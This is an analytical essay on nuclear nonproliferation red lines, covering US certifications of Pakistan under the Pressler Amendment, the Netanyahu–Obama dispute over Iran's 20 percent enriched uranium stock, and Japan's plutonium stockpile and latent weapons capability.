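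The Pressler Amendment's trigger came at a later stage of a weapons program than Reagan's limit, but its penalty was more automatic. After Reagan's 1984 letter, aid continued unless someone in the administration decided to stop it, and Adelman argued for stopping it and lost every time. Under the new law, aid stopped unless the president certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. But Congress left that finding to an administration that badly wanted the aid to continue.

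Reagan certified on 27 October 1986, four months after Adelman's memo. In November 1987 the secretary of state, George Shultz, advised him to certify again. Adelman (1987), in *Certification on Pakistan*, asked Reagan to wait, to put some pressure on Pakistan to stop enriching uranium and smuggling parts. On 17 December, the day the jury convicted Pervez, Reagan (1987), in *Letter, President Reagan to Speaker of the House, Enclosing Presidential Determination*, told Congress that he had "concluded that Pakistan does not possess a nuclear explosive device". He also argued that aid was the most effective way to dissuade Pakistan from acquiring one, which met the second condition of the law. This second claim was a prediction, so nobody could disprove it that year.

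Reagan certified once more in November 1988, but warned that the judgment might become difficult or impossible to make with any certainty as Pakistan's capabilities grew. His successor, George H. W. Bush, certified in 1989.

### Parts that are not yet a bomb

The certifications depended on the word "possess", which the certification clause leaves undefined. The administration's reading of it has to be inferred from what officials knew when they signed. In July 1986 the State Department's briefing book for Junejo's visit included an estimate that Kahuta, at full capacity, could produce enough material for several devices a year, and an assessment that Pakistan "does not possess a device". In the autumn the newspaper reported that Pakistan had enriched uranium to 93.5 percent and that in September it had carried out its second high-explosive test of the year as part of its work on a bomb trigger.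 One official said that Pakistan could assemble a bomb within two weeks. Another source said it would take less time and described the country as "two screwdriver turns" from a complete weapon.

These statements are consistent only if a set of parts does not count as a device. Reagan's 1982 limits had used the same standard, forbidding assembly and testing. The Americans had ended up with a similar line in Israel, where they tolerated all work short of final assembly. In November 1984, Glenn told Pakistani officials that they were doing what Israel had done, developing weapons but "stopping short of testing".

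A yearly certification is especially easy to get around by keeping a weapon in parts, because a country can reverse the final assembly as well as hide it. Suppose a country needs two weeks to assemble its bomb, and the U.S. president has to certify once a year that it doesn't have one. The president can truthfully sign on a Monday, and the country can have a bomb two weeks later and take it apart before the next certification. The country still gets most of the deterrent value of a weapon, because its neighbors have to assume it could have one in a crisis. Zia made use of this in early 1987 when he declared that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished.

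Accounts from Pakistan suggest that the certifications may have been wrong even on this narrow reading. Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier who served in the organization that manages Pakistan's arsenal, says that by 1984 the country had a large bomb that a C-130 transport plane could carry. Abdul Sattar, a former foreign minister, dated Pakistan's first device to 1983. Yet an American intelligence officer wrote in August 1984 that Pakistan would need at least two more years to produce a significant quantity of fissile material. The Pakistani accounts and the American estimate could both be right if the early device was complete except for its uranium core. Whether Pakistan then "possessed" a nuclear explosive device would depend on a definition that Congress had not supplied. In December 1985 the Defense Intelligence Agency was trying to confirm a source's claim that Pakistan had produced a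 finished weapon in October with Chinese help.

The law also gave American officials a reason not to learn too much. According to the Wilson Center account, the administration could not have made the certification the law required if the Pakistanis had told it the truth about the program. Zia had promised several times that he would do nothing to "embarrass" the United States. In April 1987 a senior State Department official warned that Zia was approaching a threshold he could not cross "without blatantly violating his pledge not to embarrass the President". This standard differed from the one in the law, because Zia could break the pledge only by doing something the public would notice. Nixon had similarly asked Golda Meir for no "visible" introduction of nuclear weapons.

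### The refusal of October 1990

In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and the law stopped the aid, which had been worth about $600 million a year when Reagan first certified. Pakistan also lost 28 F-16 fighter-bombers it had ordered. In a 1995 speech in the Congressional Record, a senator complained that the United States still had not delivered them.

Soviet forces had left Afghanistan in 1989, so Washington needed Pakistan less. The timing suggests that the withdrawal made Bush's refusal possible, but it may not have been the only cause. Pakistan's program had kept advancing, and Bush may have had new intelligence that made the statement harder to sign.

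The penalty came too late to deny Pakistan the ability to build a bomb. By then Pakistan had done years of explosive testing and had a bomb design, a plant that had produced weapons-grade uranium for at least four years, and an earlier batch of F-16s, a type it later modified to carry nuclear weapons. It didn't need American aid to maintain any of this, and it went on developing warheads and missiles through the 1990s.

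The same government failed to enforce both lines, for largely the same reason, so the case cannot show whether either trigger would work if enforced. If Washington had cut off aid in June 1986 over enrichment, Pakistan might have stopped, or it might have finished its weapons sooner while the Afghan resistance lost its supply route. The 5 percent limit did give Washington an earlier signal. Intelligence in 1986 pointed to a breach four years before the United States withheld certification, which was enough time to decide and act if the administration had been willing.

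The two lines failed differently. Officials knew that Pakistan had breached the 5 percent limit and said so to each other and to Zia, but no law tied a penalty to it. The law did set a penalty for possession, which the administration avoided by declining to find a breach. This was easier to do with possession than with enrichment, because it is more plausible to say that a set of parts is not a bomb than that 93 percent enrichment is below 5 percent. But the law also required the president's signature every year, which Reagan's letter did not. Once the war was over, Bush could let the existing penalty take effect by not signing, so nobody had to persuade him to impose a new one.

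India exploded several nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with tests on 28 and 30 May. President Clinton imposed sanctions on India on 13 May and on Pakistan on 30 May under another American law, which cut off aid to non-nuclear-weapon states that exploded a nuclear device. Both violations were unmistakable and the sanctions came within days, but Pakistan had already gone more than seven years without the military aid that the United States might have threatened to withdraw.

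## The dispute of 2012 over Iran: a stock of enriched uranium or a finished bomb

On 27 September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across its neck. The line showed how much enriched uranium he thought Iran could accumulate before other countries would have to stop it. President Barack Obama had refused to set such a limit and kept his own red line at a nuclear weapon. Unlike Reagan's limit for Pakistan, which covered the level of enrichment, Netanyahu's covered the amount of uranium. For the next year Iran kept its stock below the limit while it expanded the rest of its program.

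Iran, unlike Pakistan, belonged to the NPT and said its program was peaceful. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2010 Iran began enriching some uranium to 20 percent, which it said it needed as fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes.

Israel and the United States had disagreed since George W. Bush's presidency about what should trigger an attack, according to St. Louis Jewish Light's *Senators to urge Obama to make Iranian ‘capability’ a red line* (2012). Israeli officials had spoken of a "point of no return" and later of a "zone of immunity", but neither phrase came with a number that an inspector could check. Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, had promoted the second idea, which RUSI's *What is the zone of immunity?* discusses. Iran would enter the zone when its plants were so well protected that Israeli air strikes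 could no longer destroy its ability to make a bomb.

### The figures on the drawing

In *PM Netanyahu Speech to the UN General Assembly in New York* (2012), Netanyahu divided the production of material for a first bomb into three stages: making enough low-enriched uranium, then enough medium-enriched, then enough highly enriched. He said that Iran had finished the first stage, which put it 70 percent of the way to having the material, and would finish the second by the next spring or summer. The third would then take only a few months, possibly a few weeks. He put his red line "before Iran completes the second stage", and the drawing marked the end of that stage as 90 percent of the way.

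Netanyahu drew his red line one stage before Iran would have any weapons-grade uranium. Many people thought he had forbidden enrichment to weapons grade, because weapons-grade uranium is also about 90 percent uranium-235. Israelis were puzzled too. In a discussion that the Carnegie Endowment (2012) republished, the journalist Avi Issacharoff said that "the clear red line is not that clear", but he guessed correctly that Netanyahu meant an amount of enriched uranium.

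In *Bibi's Bomb* (2012), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, an anonymous analyst explained that the two percentages, 70 and 90, are shares of separative work, the processing needed to enrich uranium to a given level. A plant that has enriched uranium to 5 percent has done about 70 percent of the work of reaching weapons grade. At 20 percent enrichment, it has done about 90 percent.

The standard formula for separative work gives nearly the same result. If a plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste, it must do about 144 units of work per kilogram of uranium-235 in product enriched to 5 percent, 192 units at 20 percent, and 214 at 90 percent. The early steps take the most work because they remove most of the uranium-238.

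Netanyahu did not specify a weight of uranium in his speech. *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* (Hymans and Gratias, 2013) reports that Israeli officials later indicated that the limit was 240 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium, and estimates that this amount would put Iran one to two months from a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium. The Jerusalem Center, an Israeli research institute, put the limit at 225 kilograms, BASIC's *Iran Update 163* put it at 250, and an Israeli newspaper columnist put it at 260.

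These weights refer to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges. It is about two thirds uranium, so 240 kilograms of gas contains about 162 kilograms of uranium. Inspectors had measured the enrichment of some of Iran's material at 19.2 percent. At that level, 162 kilograms of uranium would contain about 31 kilograms of uranium-235. A plant would lose some of that while enriching the uranium to 90 percent, leaving roughly the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

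But a bomb may need much less. Earlier that September, *Where Is Israel's Red Line for Iran?* (2012), by another anonymous contributor to Arms Control Wonk, cited estimates by the analysts Cochran and Paine that a program of medium technical skill would need 4 to 9 kilograms of uranium-235. Iran's stock of 20 percent gas already contained about 11 kilograms after allowing for losses. If those estimates were right, Iran had enough for a bomb before Netanyahu drew his line. An official who used the significant quantity as a convenient unit could accept this, but it was more awkward for a government that said the line was the last point at which it could safely wait.

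### The plant and the workshop

Netanyahu compared a nuclear weapon to gunpowder and a fuse. The gunpowder is the enriched uranium, which Iran needed years and thousands of centrifuges in large plants to produce. The fuse is the detonator, which Iran could make in under a year, perhaps in a few months, in a workshop the size of a classroom. It could assemble the weapon in another small building. Nobody could count on finding either building in a country as big as Iran, so he wanted the red line at the enrichment plants, the only installations "that we can definitely see and credibly target".

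He was answering people who trusted intelligence agencies to notice when Iran began to build a weapon. He praised the agencies but noted that they had taken more than two years to discover an enrichment plant under a mountain. In his view, governments should ask when they could no longer stop Iran, rather than when it would have a bomb. By this reasoning, it is too late to stop Iran once it can move the enriched uranium from the plant to an unknown location, even if the finished weapon is still a year away.

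This is a good argument for watching material at known plants. His example also shows the argument's limit, because the installation the agencies had missed was an enrichment plant. That plant, at Fordow near Qom, was now open to inspectors, but a government that had built one in secret might build another, and a count of the declared stock would not include a hidden plant's output.

Israel might also have been unable to destroy everything it could detect. Iran did most of its 20 percent enrichment at Fordow, and Lebovic notes that Israel lacked the refueling and bunker-busting capacity of the US Air Force.

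Netanyahu argued that red lines prevent wars. He cited NATO's promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all, Kennedy's conduct in the Cuban missile crisis, and an American warning earlier in 2012 after which Iran dropped a threat to close the Strait of Hormuz. He predicted that Iran would back down again. The analyst who had explained the drawing still thought the line unwise, because bombing had "basically no chance" of ending the program and might lead Iran to speed it up. Iran's supreme leader was already hesitating over whether to build a weapon, so an attack would be worthwhile only if it delayed the program longer than his hesitation was likely to.

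### What Iran did with its 20 percent uranium

Iran went on producing uranium enriched to 20 percent but converted much of it from gas into solid uranium oxide for reactor fuel. Centrifuges cannot enrich the oxide, so Israeli officials counted only the remaining gas toward their limit. The figures below come from IAEA reports, as summarized by the September blog post, the Jerusalem Center, the Arms Control Association's *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (2013), and Davenport and Kimball's *The August IAEA Report on Iran* (2013).

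| IAEA report | Total 20 percent gas produced since 2010 | Remaining as gas | Converted, diluted or set aside for conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 kg | 91 kg | 98 kg |
| February 2013 | 280 kg | 167 kg | 113 kg |
| May 2013 | 324 kg | 182 kg | 142 kg |
| August 2013 | 372 kg | 186 kg | 186 kg |

By early 2013 Iran had produced more than 240 kilograms in total, so it would have crossed the line if it had converted none of it. At the end of April, Netanyahu himself said that Iran had not crossed the line, according to a headline in the Carnegie Endowment's *Reconverting Iran's U3O8 to UF6* (2013).

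Nelson argued in the Iran Times that September that the threat had worked, in *Netanyahu seems to have scared off Islamic Rep* (2013). But Iran had already set aside about half of its 20 percent uranium for fuel before Netanyahu spoke, so the speech cannot have started the practice. Barak thought earlier talk of Israeli or American strikes might have done so. In late October 2012 he said that the conversion allowed Israel to consider delaying "the moment of truth" by eight to ten months, according to The Forward's *Iran’s Nuclear Slowdown Puts Off War For Now*.

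The pace of conversion is better evidence that Iran was managing its stock with the limit in mind. Between August 2012 and February 2013, Iran produced about 91 kilograms and removed only about 15 from the gas stock, which grew by 76. In the next six months it produced about the same amount but removed 73, so the stock grew by only 19. Iran let the stock rise quickly while it was far below the limit, then nearly stopped its growth well short of 240 kilograms.

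Other motives could have produced the same pattern. Iran had a reactor to fuel, it held a presidential election in June 2013, and it wanted relief from sanctions that had cut its oil exports. NDTV (2013) reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed the conversion in February and said Iran had sent all its reports on the work to the IAEA. The threat probably had some influence, but nobody outside the Iranian government could say how much.

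Staying below the line did little to hold Iran back, because it could advance in ways the line did not cover. Between the May and August reports, its stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent grew from 6,357 to 6,774 kilograms. At Natanz, the number of basic centrifuges installed rose from 13,555 to 15,416, and the number of more advanced ones from 689 to 1,008, though the advanced machines were not yet enriching uranium. Iran was also building a heavy-water reactor at Arak that could eventually produce enough plutonium for about one and a half bombs a year, although it had no plant to separate plutonium from spent fuel.

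More centrifuges would also let Iran cross the line faster whenever it chose. At Fordow it had installed 2,710 centrifuges and was running 696. Netanyahu complained in March 2013 that Iran was "putting itself in a position to cross that line very quickly", as reported in The Forward's *Obama Won’t Trip Over Netanyahu’s Iran ‘Red Line’*. An Israeli official said Iran might collect 230 to 240 kilograms, make the last few kilograms between two of the inspectors' weekly visits, and move everything to a secret site. BASIC estimated that Iran could make about 25 kilograms a month at full capacity, or 6 a week, so a stock of 235 kilograms could pass 240 before the inspectors returned.

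The conversion was also reversible. Davenport and Kimball reported that Iran could turn the oxide back into gas in as little as one to two weeks, though it might lose up to 60 percent of the material and inspectors would probably notice. A Western envoy had put the time at a month or two. By July 2014 the oxide alone was enough for a bomb if Iran turned it back into gas and enriched it further, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Near 20 Percent Stock*.

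Mark Fitzpatrick, a former State Department official, said that Iran could push back the red line "as long as it wants". He also doubted that any government would decide between war and peace over a few kilograms of 20 percent uranium. This is the salami-slicing problem, since the 240th kilogram is no different from the 239th. But Fitzpatrick credited Netanyahu with drawing attention to a specific danger after years of general Israeli threats. Gary Samore, who had advised Obama on nuclear proliferation, preferred to call the red line a "red zone". Iran had never enriched uranium to weapons grade, so it could not know exactly how much 20 percent material it would need.

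The interim deal that Iran and six powers reached in November 2013 closed more of these routes than the red line had. Iran stopped installing centrifuges, capped its production of low-enriched uranium, halted work on the Arak reactor and accepted daily inspections. Its stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, which had reached 209 kilograms by January 2014, was gone by July, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* (2014). In return Iran got limited relief from sanctions, whereas by respecting the red line it would only have avoided an attack.

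### Obama's line at a weapon

Obama said in September 2012 that "we're not going to accept Iran having a nuclear weapon", but he did not say what counted as having one. Tandler (2012), in *The Thin Red Line*, had collected his officials' statements that February and found no definition in them. The closest came from the CIA director, David Petraeus, and the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, who said that enrichment to weapons grade would be an important indicator that Iran was seeking a bomb.

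Tandler argued that if only 90 percent enrichment would trigger action, Iran could apparently enrich to any lower level, at any pace and in any number of plants. Officials also said that Iran had not decided to build a weapon, although they knew it had tested explosives in suspicious ways and studied how to fit a nuclear warhead on a missile. They appeared ready to tolerate more such work. The penalty was uncertain too. General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the United States would reopen the Strait of Hormuz if Iran closed it, but that preventing Iran from getting nuclear weapons "doesn't mean dropping bombs necessarily".

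Two weeks before the UN speech, Obama had made clear to Netanyahu in an hour-long phone call that he would not adopt a more specific line. PBS NewsHour's *Netanyahu Raises With 'Red Line'; Obama Still Keeping Cards Close* (2012) reported the reasons. "Wherever you set the line," one official said, "you're telling the other side they can go right up to it". A red line would also commit the United States to military action at a time the adversary chose.

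Iran's conduct in 2013 supports the official's objection. But the objection applies to any stated line, including Obama's own, which let Iran go further before it faced a response. The administration could reduce this problem only by leaving its line vague, so that Iran would not know how far it could safely go. Israel later came to share this concern. In 2023 its government avoided declaring a public red line at 90 percent enrichment because Iran might stockpile uranium just below that level, according to The Algemeiner's *Israel Threatens Military Strike if Iran Enriches Uranium Above 60 Percent*, which drew on Axios' *Scoop* (2023).

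If a red line is vague, a rival may conclude that the government has not made up its mind. But Lebovic says that explicit lines tempt the target to "snuggle up" to them, and that they push the government to act mainly to protect its credibility. He points to Obama's August 2012 warning against using chemical weapons in Syria. Obama had not said how much use would cross the line, but critics still accused him of weakness when he did not respond forcefully.

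Obama also had more time to act than his wording suggested. In March 2013 he told Israeli television that Iran would need more than a year to get a weapon, and that "we don't want to cut it too close". Clapper said that month that Iran could not divert its inspected uranium and produce enough weapons-grade material for a bomb before somebody noticed. If he was right, American forces could act after Iran started to enrich toward 90 percent and before it had a bomb. The red line would fail if Iran made the material at an uninspected plant.

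### The capability that senators did not define

Several senators thought that a red line at a finished weapon would come too late. On 21 September 2012, six days before Netanyahu's speech, the Senate voted 90 to 1 for a resolution against letting Iran acquire a "nuclear weapons capability", according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. The resolution, reproduced in the U.S. Institute of Peace's *U.S. Senate Rejects Containment Policy on Iran*, also rejected any policy of containing an Iran with that capability, but explicitly did not authorize the use of force.

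Its sponsors had not settled what the phrase meant. Talking Points Memo's *Senators Promise War With ‘Nuclear Capable’ Iran, Don’t Define ‘Capable’* quotes one of them, Joe Lieberman, telling reporters who asked, "I guess everybody will determine for themselves what that means". He then said that to him it meant Iran would have all the components of a weapon.

The definition of "capability" could move the line by years. American intelligence agencies had judged since 2007 that Iran had the scientific, technical and industrial capacity to produce a nuclear weapon eventually. If that counted as capability, Iran had crossed the line five years before the Senate voted. Many people understood Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president that year, to mean a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium, and Iran had not reached that point. One speaker in the Senate debate cited a three-part definition: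 producing the material, having a way to deliver a weapon, and designing, building and testing the warhead. He concluded, according to the Congressional Record (2012), that the Senate and the president held the same position.

This vagueness helped the resolution pass, because senators who wanted an earlier attack and senators who wanted to support Obama could both vote for it. The resolution was much less useful as a warning to Iran, because an Iranian official could not have worked out from it what to stop doing.

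### Would Iran have tested a bomb?

Hymans and Gratias thought the two red lines reflected a disagreement about how Iran would behave. If Iran would build its weapons in secret and never test them, it makes sense to treat a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as almost equivalent to a bomb. Waiting for a weapon is reasonable if Iran would test a device before adding any weapons to its arsenal, because outsiders would detect the test. They argued that Iran would test, and that Obama's line was therefore easier to defend.

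Hymans and Gratias first made a general case for using a test as the sign that a country has nuclear weapons. States want these weapons mainly to deter others, and a secret arsenal deters nobody. The NPT itself uses a test to identify its nuclear-weapon states. Above all, a test replaces a guess with evidence. In the early 1990s, American officials assumed that North Korea had one or two weapons because they estimated it had enough plutonium for them. When it finally tested a device in 2006, the device largely failed. Hymans and Gratias think North Korea had bluffed two administrations that relied on estimates of its material. Japan has enough material for thousands of bombs but has built none.

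Hymans and Gratias counted ten states that had acquired nuclear weapons and found only one, Israel, that had almost certainly put them into service without a test. Other scholars add South Africa and Pakistan. Hymans and Gratias replied that South Africa probably took part in a secret test in 1979, the year of the unexplained double flash. On Pakistan, they cited its former president Pervez Musharraf, who said the country had no operational weapons until about a year after its 1998 tests. The physicist Samar Mubarakmand said Pakistan had needed those tests to validate its design. If this account of Pakistan is right, American presidents who certified in the 1980s that it did not possess a bomb may have been closer to the truth than their critics thought.

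The count includes too few relevant cases to support a general rule. The first five nuclear powers tested when doing so brought little penalty. Of the five that followed, India and North Korea clearly tested first, Israel did not, and the other two are in dispute. Hymans and Gratias accepted that Iran might be an exception, and the second half of their argument was about Iran in particular.

They argued that Israel had kept an untested arsenal under unusual conditions that Iran did not share:

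- Israelis were uneasy about the bomb and had a state strong enough to keep it secret, while Iranian factions competed in public over the nuclear program.
- The United States helped Israel to keep quiet and would never do so for Iran.
- Israel had no nuclear-armed rival in its region, whereas Iran faced Israel and the United States and bordered Pakistan.
- Israel had excellent scientists and reportedly had data from French tests. Iran had a poor technical record and seemed interested in an implosion design, which squeezes the uranium with explosives and is harder to trust without a test.

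They also rejected the idea that Iran would hide a bomb to avoid sanctions. Iran was already under sanctions, and a government that neither confirms nor denies having weapons cannot satisfy countries demanding proof that it has none. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had faced the same problem before 2003.

Because Iran had no record of nuclear tests, Hymans and Gratias studied its missile tests. Using English and Farsi news reports, they listed every publicly reported flight of an Iranian medium-range missile or space rocket since the first in 1998. They found 35, 11 by the end of 2005 and 24 after that. Four of the first seven failed. Hymans and Gratias classed 16 of the 35 as mainly technical, 12 as signals to foreign governments and 7 as aimed at the Iranian public, often on national or religious holidays. Israel had put its first ballistic missiles into service without a known test flight from its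 own territory, and the first known one was in 1987.

Iran tested missiles more often as sanctions and threats of attack increased. Five of its medium-range missile tests came after the UN Security Council banned them in 2010. Hymans and Gratias concluded that Iranian leaders thought tests strengthened their position and would not trust a weapon they had not tested. Hymans and Gratias wrote that if Iran had enough uranium for a bomb, it would be like a football team in the red zone, close to scoring but not yet there.

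The missile record is good evidence that Iranian leaders like to display weapons that work, but weaker evidence about whether they would test a nuclear one. A missile can carry an ordinary warhead, so Iran could fly one without admitting that it had lied about its nuclear intentions. A nuclear test would make denial impossible and might bring an immediate attack. Iran had built no nuclear weapon before the strikes of 2025 and 2026, so events have not settled the question.

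### Replies from Gates, Lebovic, and Bowen and Moran

Robert Gates, who had been Obama's first defense secretary, raised a problem that officials had already faced with Israel and Pakistan. If Iran went to the threshold and stopped, he asked, "how do you tell that they have not assembled?" He did not know how anyone could verify it, but he thought American intelligence would see preparations for a full-scale test. Hymans and Gratias relied on that second judgment, since detecting a test would make it unnecessary to find the assembly workshop. Their approach works only if Iran would not deploy a bomb without testing it. Otherwise, there is no way to tell whether Iran has assembled one.

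Lebovic accepted much of the case for expecting a test, but his main objection was that Iran could first hide and disperse a large stock of enriched uranium, build several crude devices and then explode one to make sure the design worked. An attacker would then have to find many scattered targets instead of a few enrichment plants, and might hesitate because it did not know how many bombs were left. A test can therefore be the best proof that a state has nuclear weapons and still be a bad trigger for action to stop it from getting them. To prevent an Iranian bomb, the United States would have had to act on signs that a test was coming, and Hymans and Gratias did not work out how much time those signs would give.

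Bowen and Moran (2014), in *Iran's Nuclear Programme*, objected that Hymans and Gratias had concentrated on how Iran would acquire a bomb and said too little about the possibility that it would stop just short of one. They called hedging "nuclear latency with intent" and looked for signs of intent in Iran's technical work, domestic politics and diplomacy. Iran's only power reactor ran on Russian fuel, and any other was at least ten years away, so its large enrichment program made little economic sense. Iran had also hidden nuclear plants and bought equipment through front companies, including 1,163 of the 1,767 valves it sought for the Arak reactor. Yet it appeared to have suspended its specifically military work in 2003.

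They also quoted Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former Iranian president, who told an American scholar in 2005 that Iran needed only to be able to enrich uranium and master the fuel cycle, because its neighbors would "draw the proper conclusions". He was describing a deterrent based on capability alone. A government with that aim could stay below both Obama's red line, a weapon, and Netanyahu's, 240 kilograms, indefinitely while shortening the time it would need to build a bomb.

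Bowen and Moran thought that Iran was hedging partly by default. Its factions disagreed about much else but agreed that enrichment was a national right and a mark of status, so no leader could easily give it up. Advancing the program without building a weapon kept most factions satisfied. Bowen and Moran therefore advised other governments to accept some hedging and keep it at a low level of latency, and they saw the 2013 interim deal as a step toward this. They admitted that intent is hard to prove and that a hedger can look much like a state taking a slow route to a bomb. Their remedy depends less on judging intent correctly than a red line does, because a limit on centrifuges and stocks lengthens the time to a bomb whether the government is hedging or has already decided to build one.

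Lebovic saw the arguments about tests and kilograms as a distraction from the question of motive. He pointed out that a larger stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent was no more dangerous than additional centrifuges making low-enriched uranium, which could eventually supply a whole arsenal. He also asked why Iran attracted so much attention when Japan and South Korea had more developed nuclear industries. He answered that governments had already judged Iran's intentions and chose their lines to match. People who thought a bomb would do little for Iran preferred distant or vague lines, while those who thought Iran would use one, or use it to coerce its neighbors, wanted lines close to where Iran already was.

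Some critics of American policy had proposed a line based directly on bad faith, such as breaking or abandoning NPT obligations. Lebovic was also wary of this, because in 2002 American agencies had read Iraq's lack of cooperation as evidence of hidden weapons that did not exist.

Different views of Iran's motives explain only part of the disagreement between Obama and Netanyahu. As Lebovic himself notes, Israel was more exposed than the United States to an Iranian bomb and less able to destroy buried plants. Even if Israeli and American officials had agreed completely about what Iran wanted, Israel would still have needed the earlier trigger, because its aircraft would have lost the ability to stop the program before American aircraft did.

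## Japan's ability to build a weapon and the absence of a line against it

Japan has enough separated plutonium on its own soil for more than a thousand bombs, yet no government has declared a red line against its ability to build one. Lebovic asked why Iran attracted so much more attention than Japan. The question applies to any red line based on capability, because if being able to build a weapon soon were enough to justify a threat, Japan would have faced one decades ago.

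### Plutonium, plants and rockets

Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor is running. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium, which can be used in new reactor fuel or a bomb. Japan imports most of its energy, and after the oil crises of the 1970s it set out to reuse its plutonium as fuel. *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (Albessard, 2026) describes the resulting program as larger than that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons.

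At the end of 2025 Japan owned about 44.4 metric tons of separated plutonium, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). About 9.9 tons were in Japan, and the rest was in Britain (21.7 tons) and France (12.8 tons), where Japanese utilities had paid to have fuel reprocessed. The stock in Japan comes to about 1,240 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. Another 201 tons remained in spent fuel, which Japan would have to reprocess before it could use the plutonium.

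The stock of plutonium held in Japan grew by 1.3 tons during 2025, although no Japanese plant separated any that year. The added plutonium came from France in fuel for two reactors at Takahama. Most of the plutonium in Japan is in mixed oxide (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides.

Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, has closed. A much larger one at Rokkasho, designed to separate about 8 tons of plutonium a year, has been under construction since 1993, and its owner has repeatedly postponed its completion. Rokkasho also has a centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for power reactors.

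Japan has launched satellites since 1970. Its Epsilon rocket burns solid fuel, as many long-range missiles do, and its engineers have some experience with re-entry from bringing capsules back intact from asteroids. But a space rocket takes days to prepare at a known site, whereas a useful missile must be ready quickly, survive an attack and deliver a warhead accurately.

### Six months or five years

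Published estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon differ by a factor of ten. A senior lawmaker told Reuters in 2025 that Japan could build one in as little as six months, according to Defense Priorities' *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable* (2025). Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at Defense Priorities, gave a longer estimate for a device that would fit on a missile. The longest estimate, three to five years, comes from an internal Japanese government report leaked to the newspaper Sankei Shimbun and covered in Reuters' *Nuclear warhead would take Japan 3-5 yrs* (2006). Arms Control Wonk's *The Sankei Article on Japanese Nukes* (2006) gives the projected cost as 200 to 300 billion yen.

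| Source | What Japan would build | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Senior lawmaker, 2025 | A nuclear weapon | As little as 6 months |
| Levite and Dalton, 2026 | Nuclear weapons | "A matter of months" |
| Kavanagh, 2025 | A device small enough for a missile | Within a couple of years |
| Internal government report, 2006 | A prototype of a small warhead | At least 3 to 5 years |

The estimates differ partly because only the two longest specify a small device or warhead, which takes more work than a crude bomb.

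They also depend on whether Japan could use the plutonium it has. Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is about 93 percent plutonium-239. Fuel that has spent years in a power reactor contains more of the other isotopes, which give off heat and emit stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early. In Japan's domestic stock, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 together make up about 67 percent. The 2006 report rejected power-reactor fuel and called for a new graphite-moderated reactor to make better plutonium, which would take years to build. But the United States successfully tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, and the IAEA uses the same significant quantity for both grades. Japan could skip the new reactor if it accepted a less reliable or less convenient bomb.

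To plan inspections, the IAEA assumes that a state could turn mixed oxide into metal bomb components in one to three weeks if it has already built and tested the rest of the weapon. As far as outsiders know, Japan has not done this. Albessard lists detonation, metallurgy and miniaturization among the technologies Japan has not fully mastered.

The six-month estimate is poorly supported. Arms Control Wonk (2006) collected several versions of it, including a claim that Japan was "a screwdriver away" from a bomb, and found that only Levite had offered any evidence. A 2007 follow-up post there traced the idea to the mid-1970s, when a careful study by John Endicott had suggested a much longer time. People who quote short times may also want to influence Washington. Albessard notes that conservative leaders' statements about Japan's capability can signal to the United States that it should strengthen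 its guarantees. The lawmaker who spoke of six months also said Japan should consider a bomb if trust in American protection broke down.

Japan does not fit clearly anywhere on Levite and Dalton's scale. It could build a weapon quickly enough to count as a threshold state, but their full definition also requires an intention to become one, and without that Japan has only latency.

### Why governments have tolerated it

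Japan accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material and has also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use during 2025. Japan also publishes its plutonium holdings to the kilogram every year. In *Reference Material*, an article for a Japanese citizens' group, Matsukubo complains that officials have combined two operators' holdings and given less detail about each plant, starting with the figures for the end of 2022.

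Plutonium accounting has limits even when the owner cooperates. In 2025, measurements at the reprocessing plants were 3.2 kilograms below the recorded amount. The Cabinet Office says such gaps can come from measurement error or from powder sticking to equipment. The gap was less than half a significant quantity, but the plants separated no plutonium that year. If Rokkasho ran at full capacity, a 1 percent error would be 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities, and inspectors would have to rely more on cameras, seals and process monitoring.

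The United States, the country best placed to stop Japan's reprocessing, has also consented to it, which is part of the reason Japan has a large program. Japan needed this consent because much of its fuel came from American suppliers, and the US government kept the right to approve what was done with it afterwards. In 1977 President Carter, who wanted to discourage the use of plutonium worldwide, objected to the start of the new plant at Tokai. After months of talks, he let it run on a limited scale. An agreement that took effect in 1988 gave Japan advance consent for thirty years. Since 2018 it has remained in force with no fixed end date, but either government can end it with six months' notice.

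The alliance also removes much of Japan's reason to build a bomb, since the United States promises to defend it with all its forces, including nuclear ones. A 1955 Japanese law limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced the three non-nuclear principles, which say that Japan will not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Parliament adopted the principles in 1971 as national policy, which is weaker than law, and later governments from Sato's party consistently declined to make them law. Sato did not want the principles to overshadow the American nuclear guarantee.

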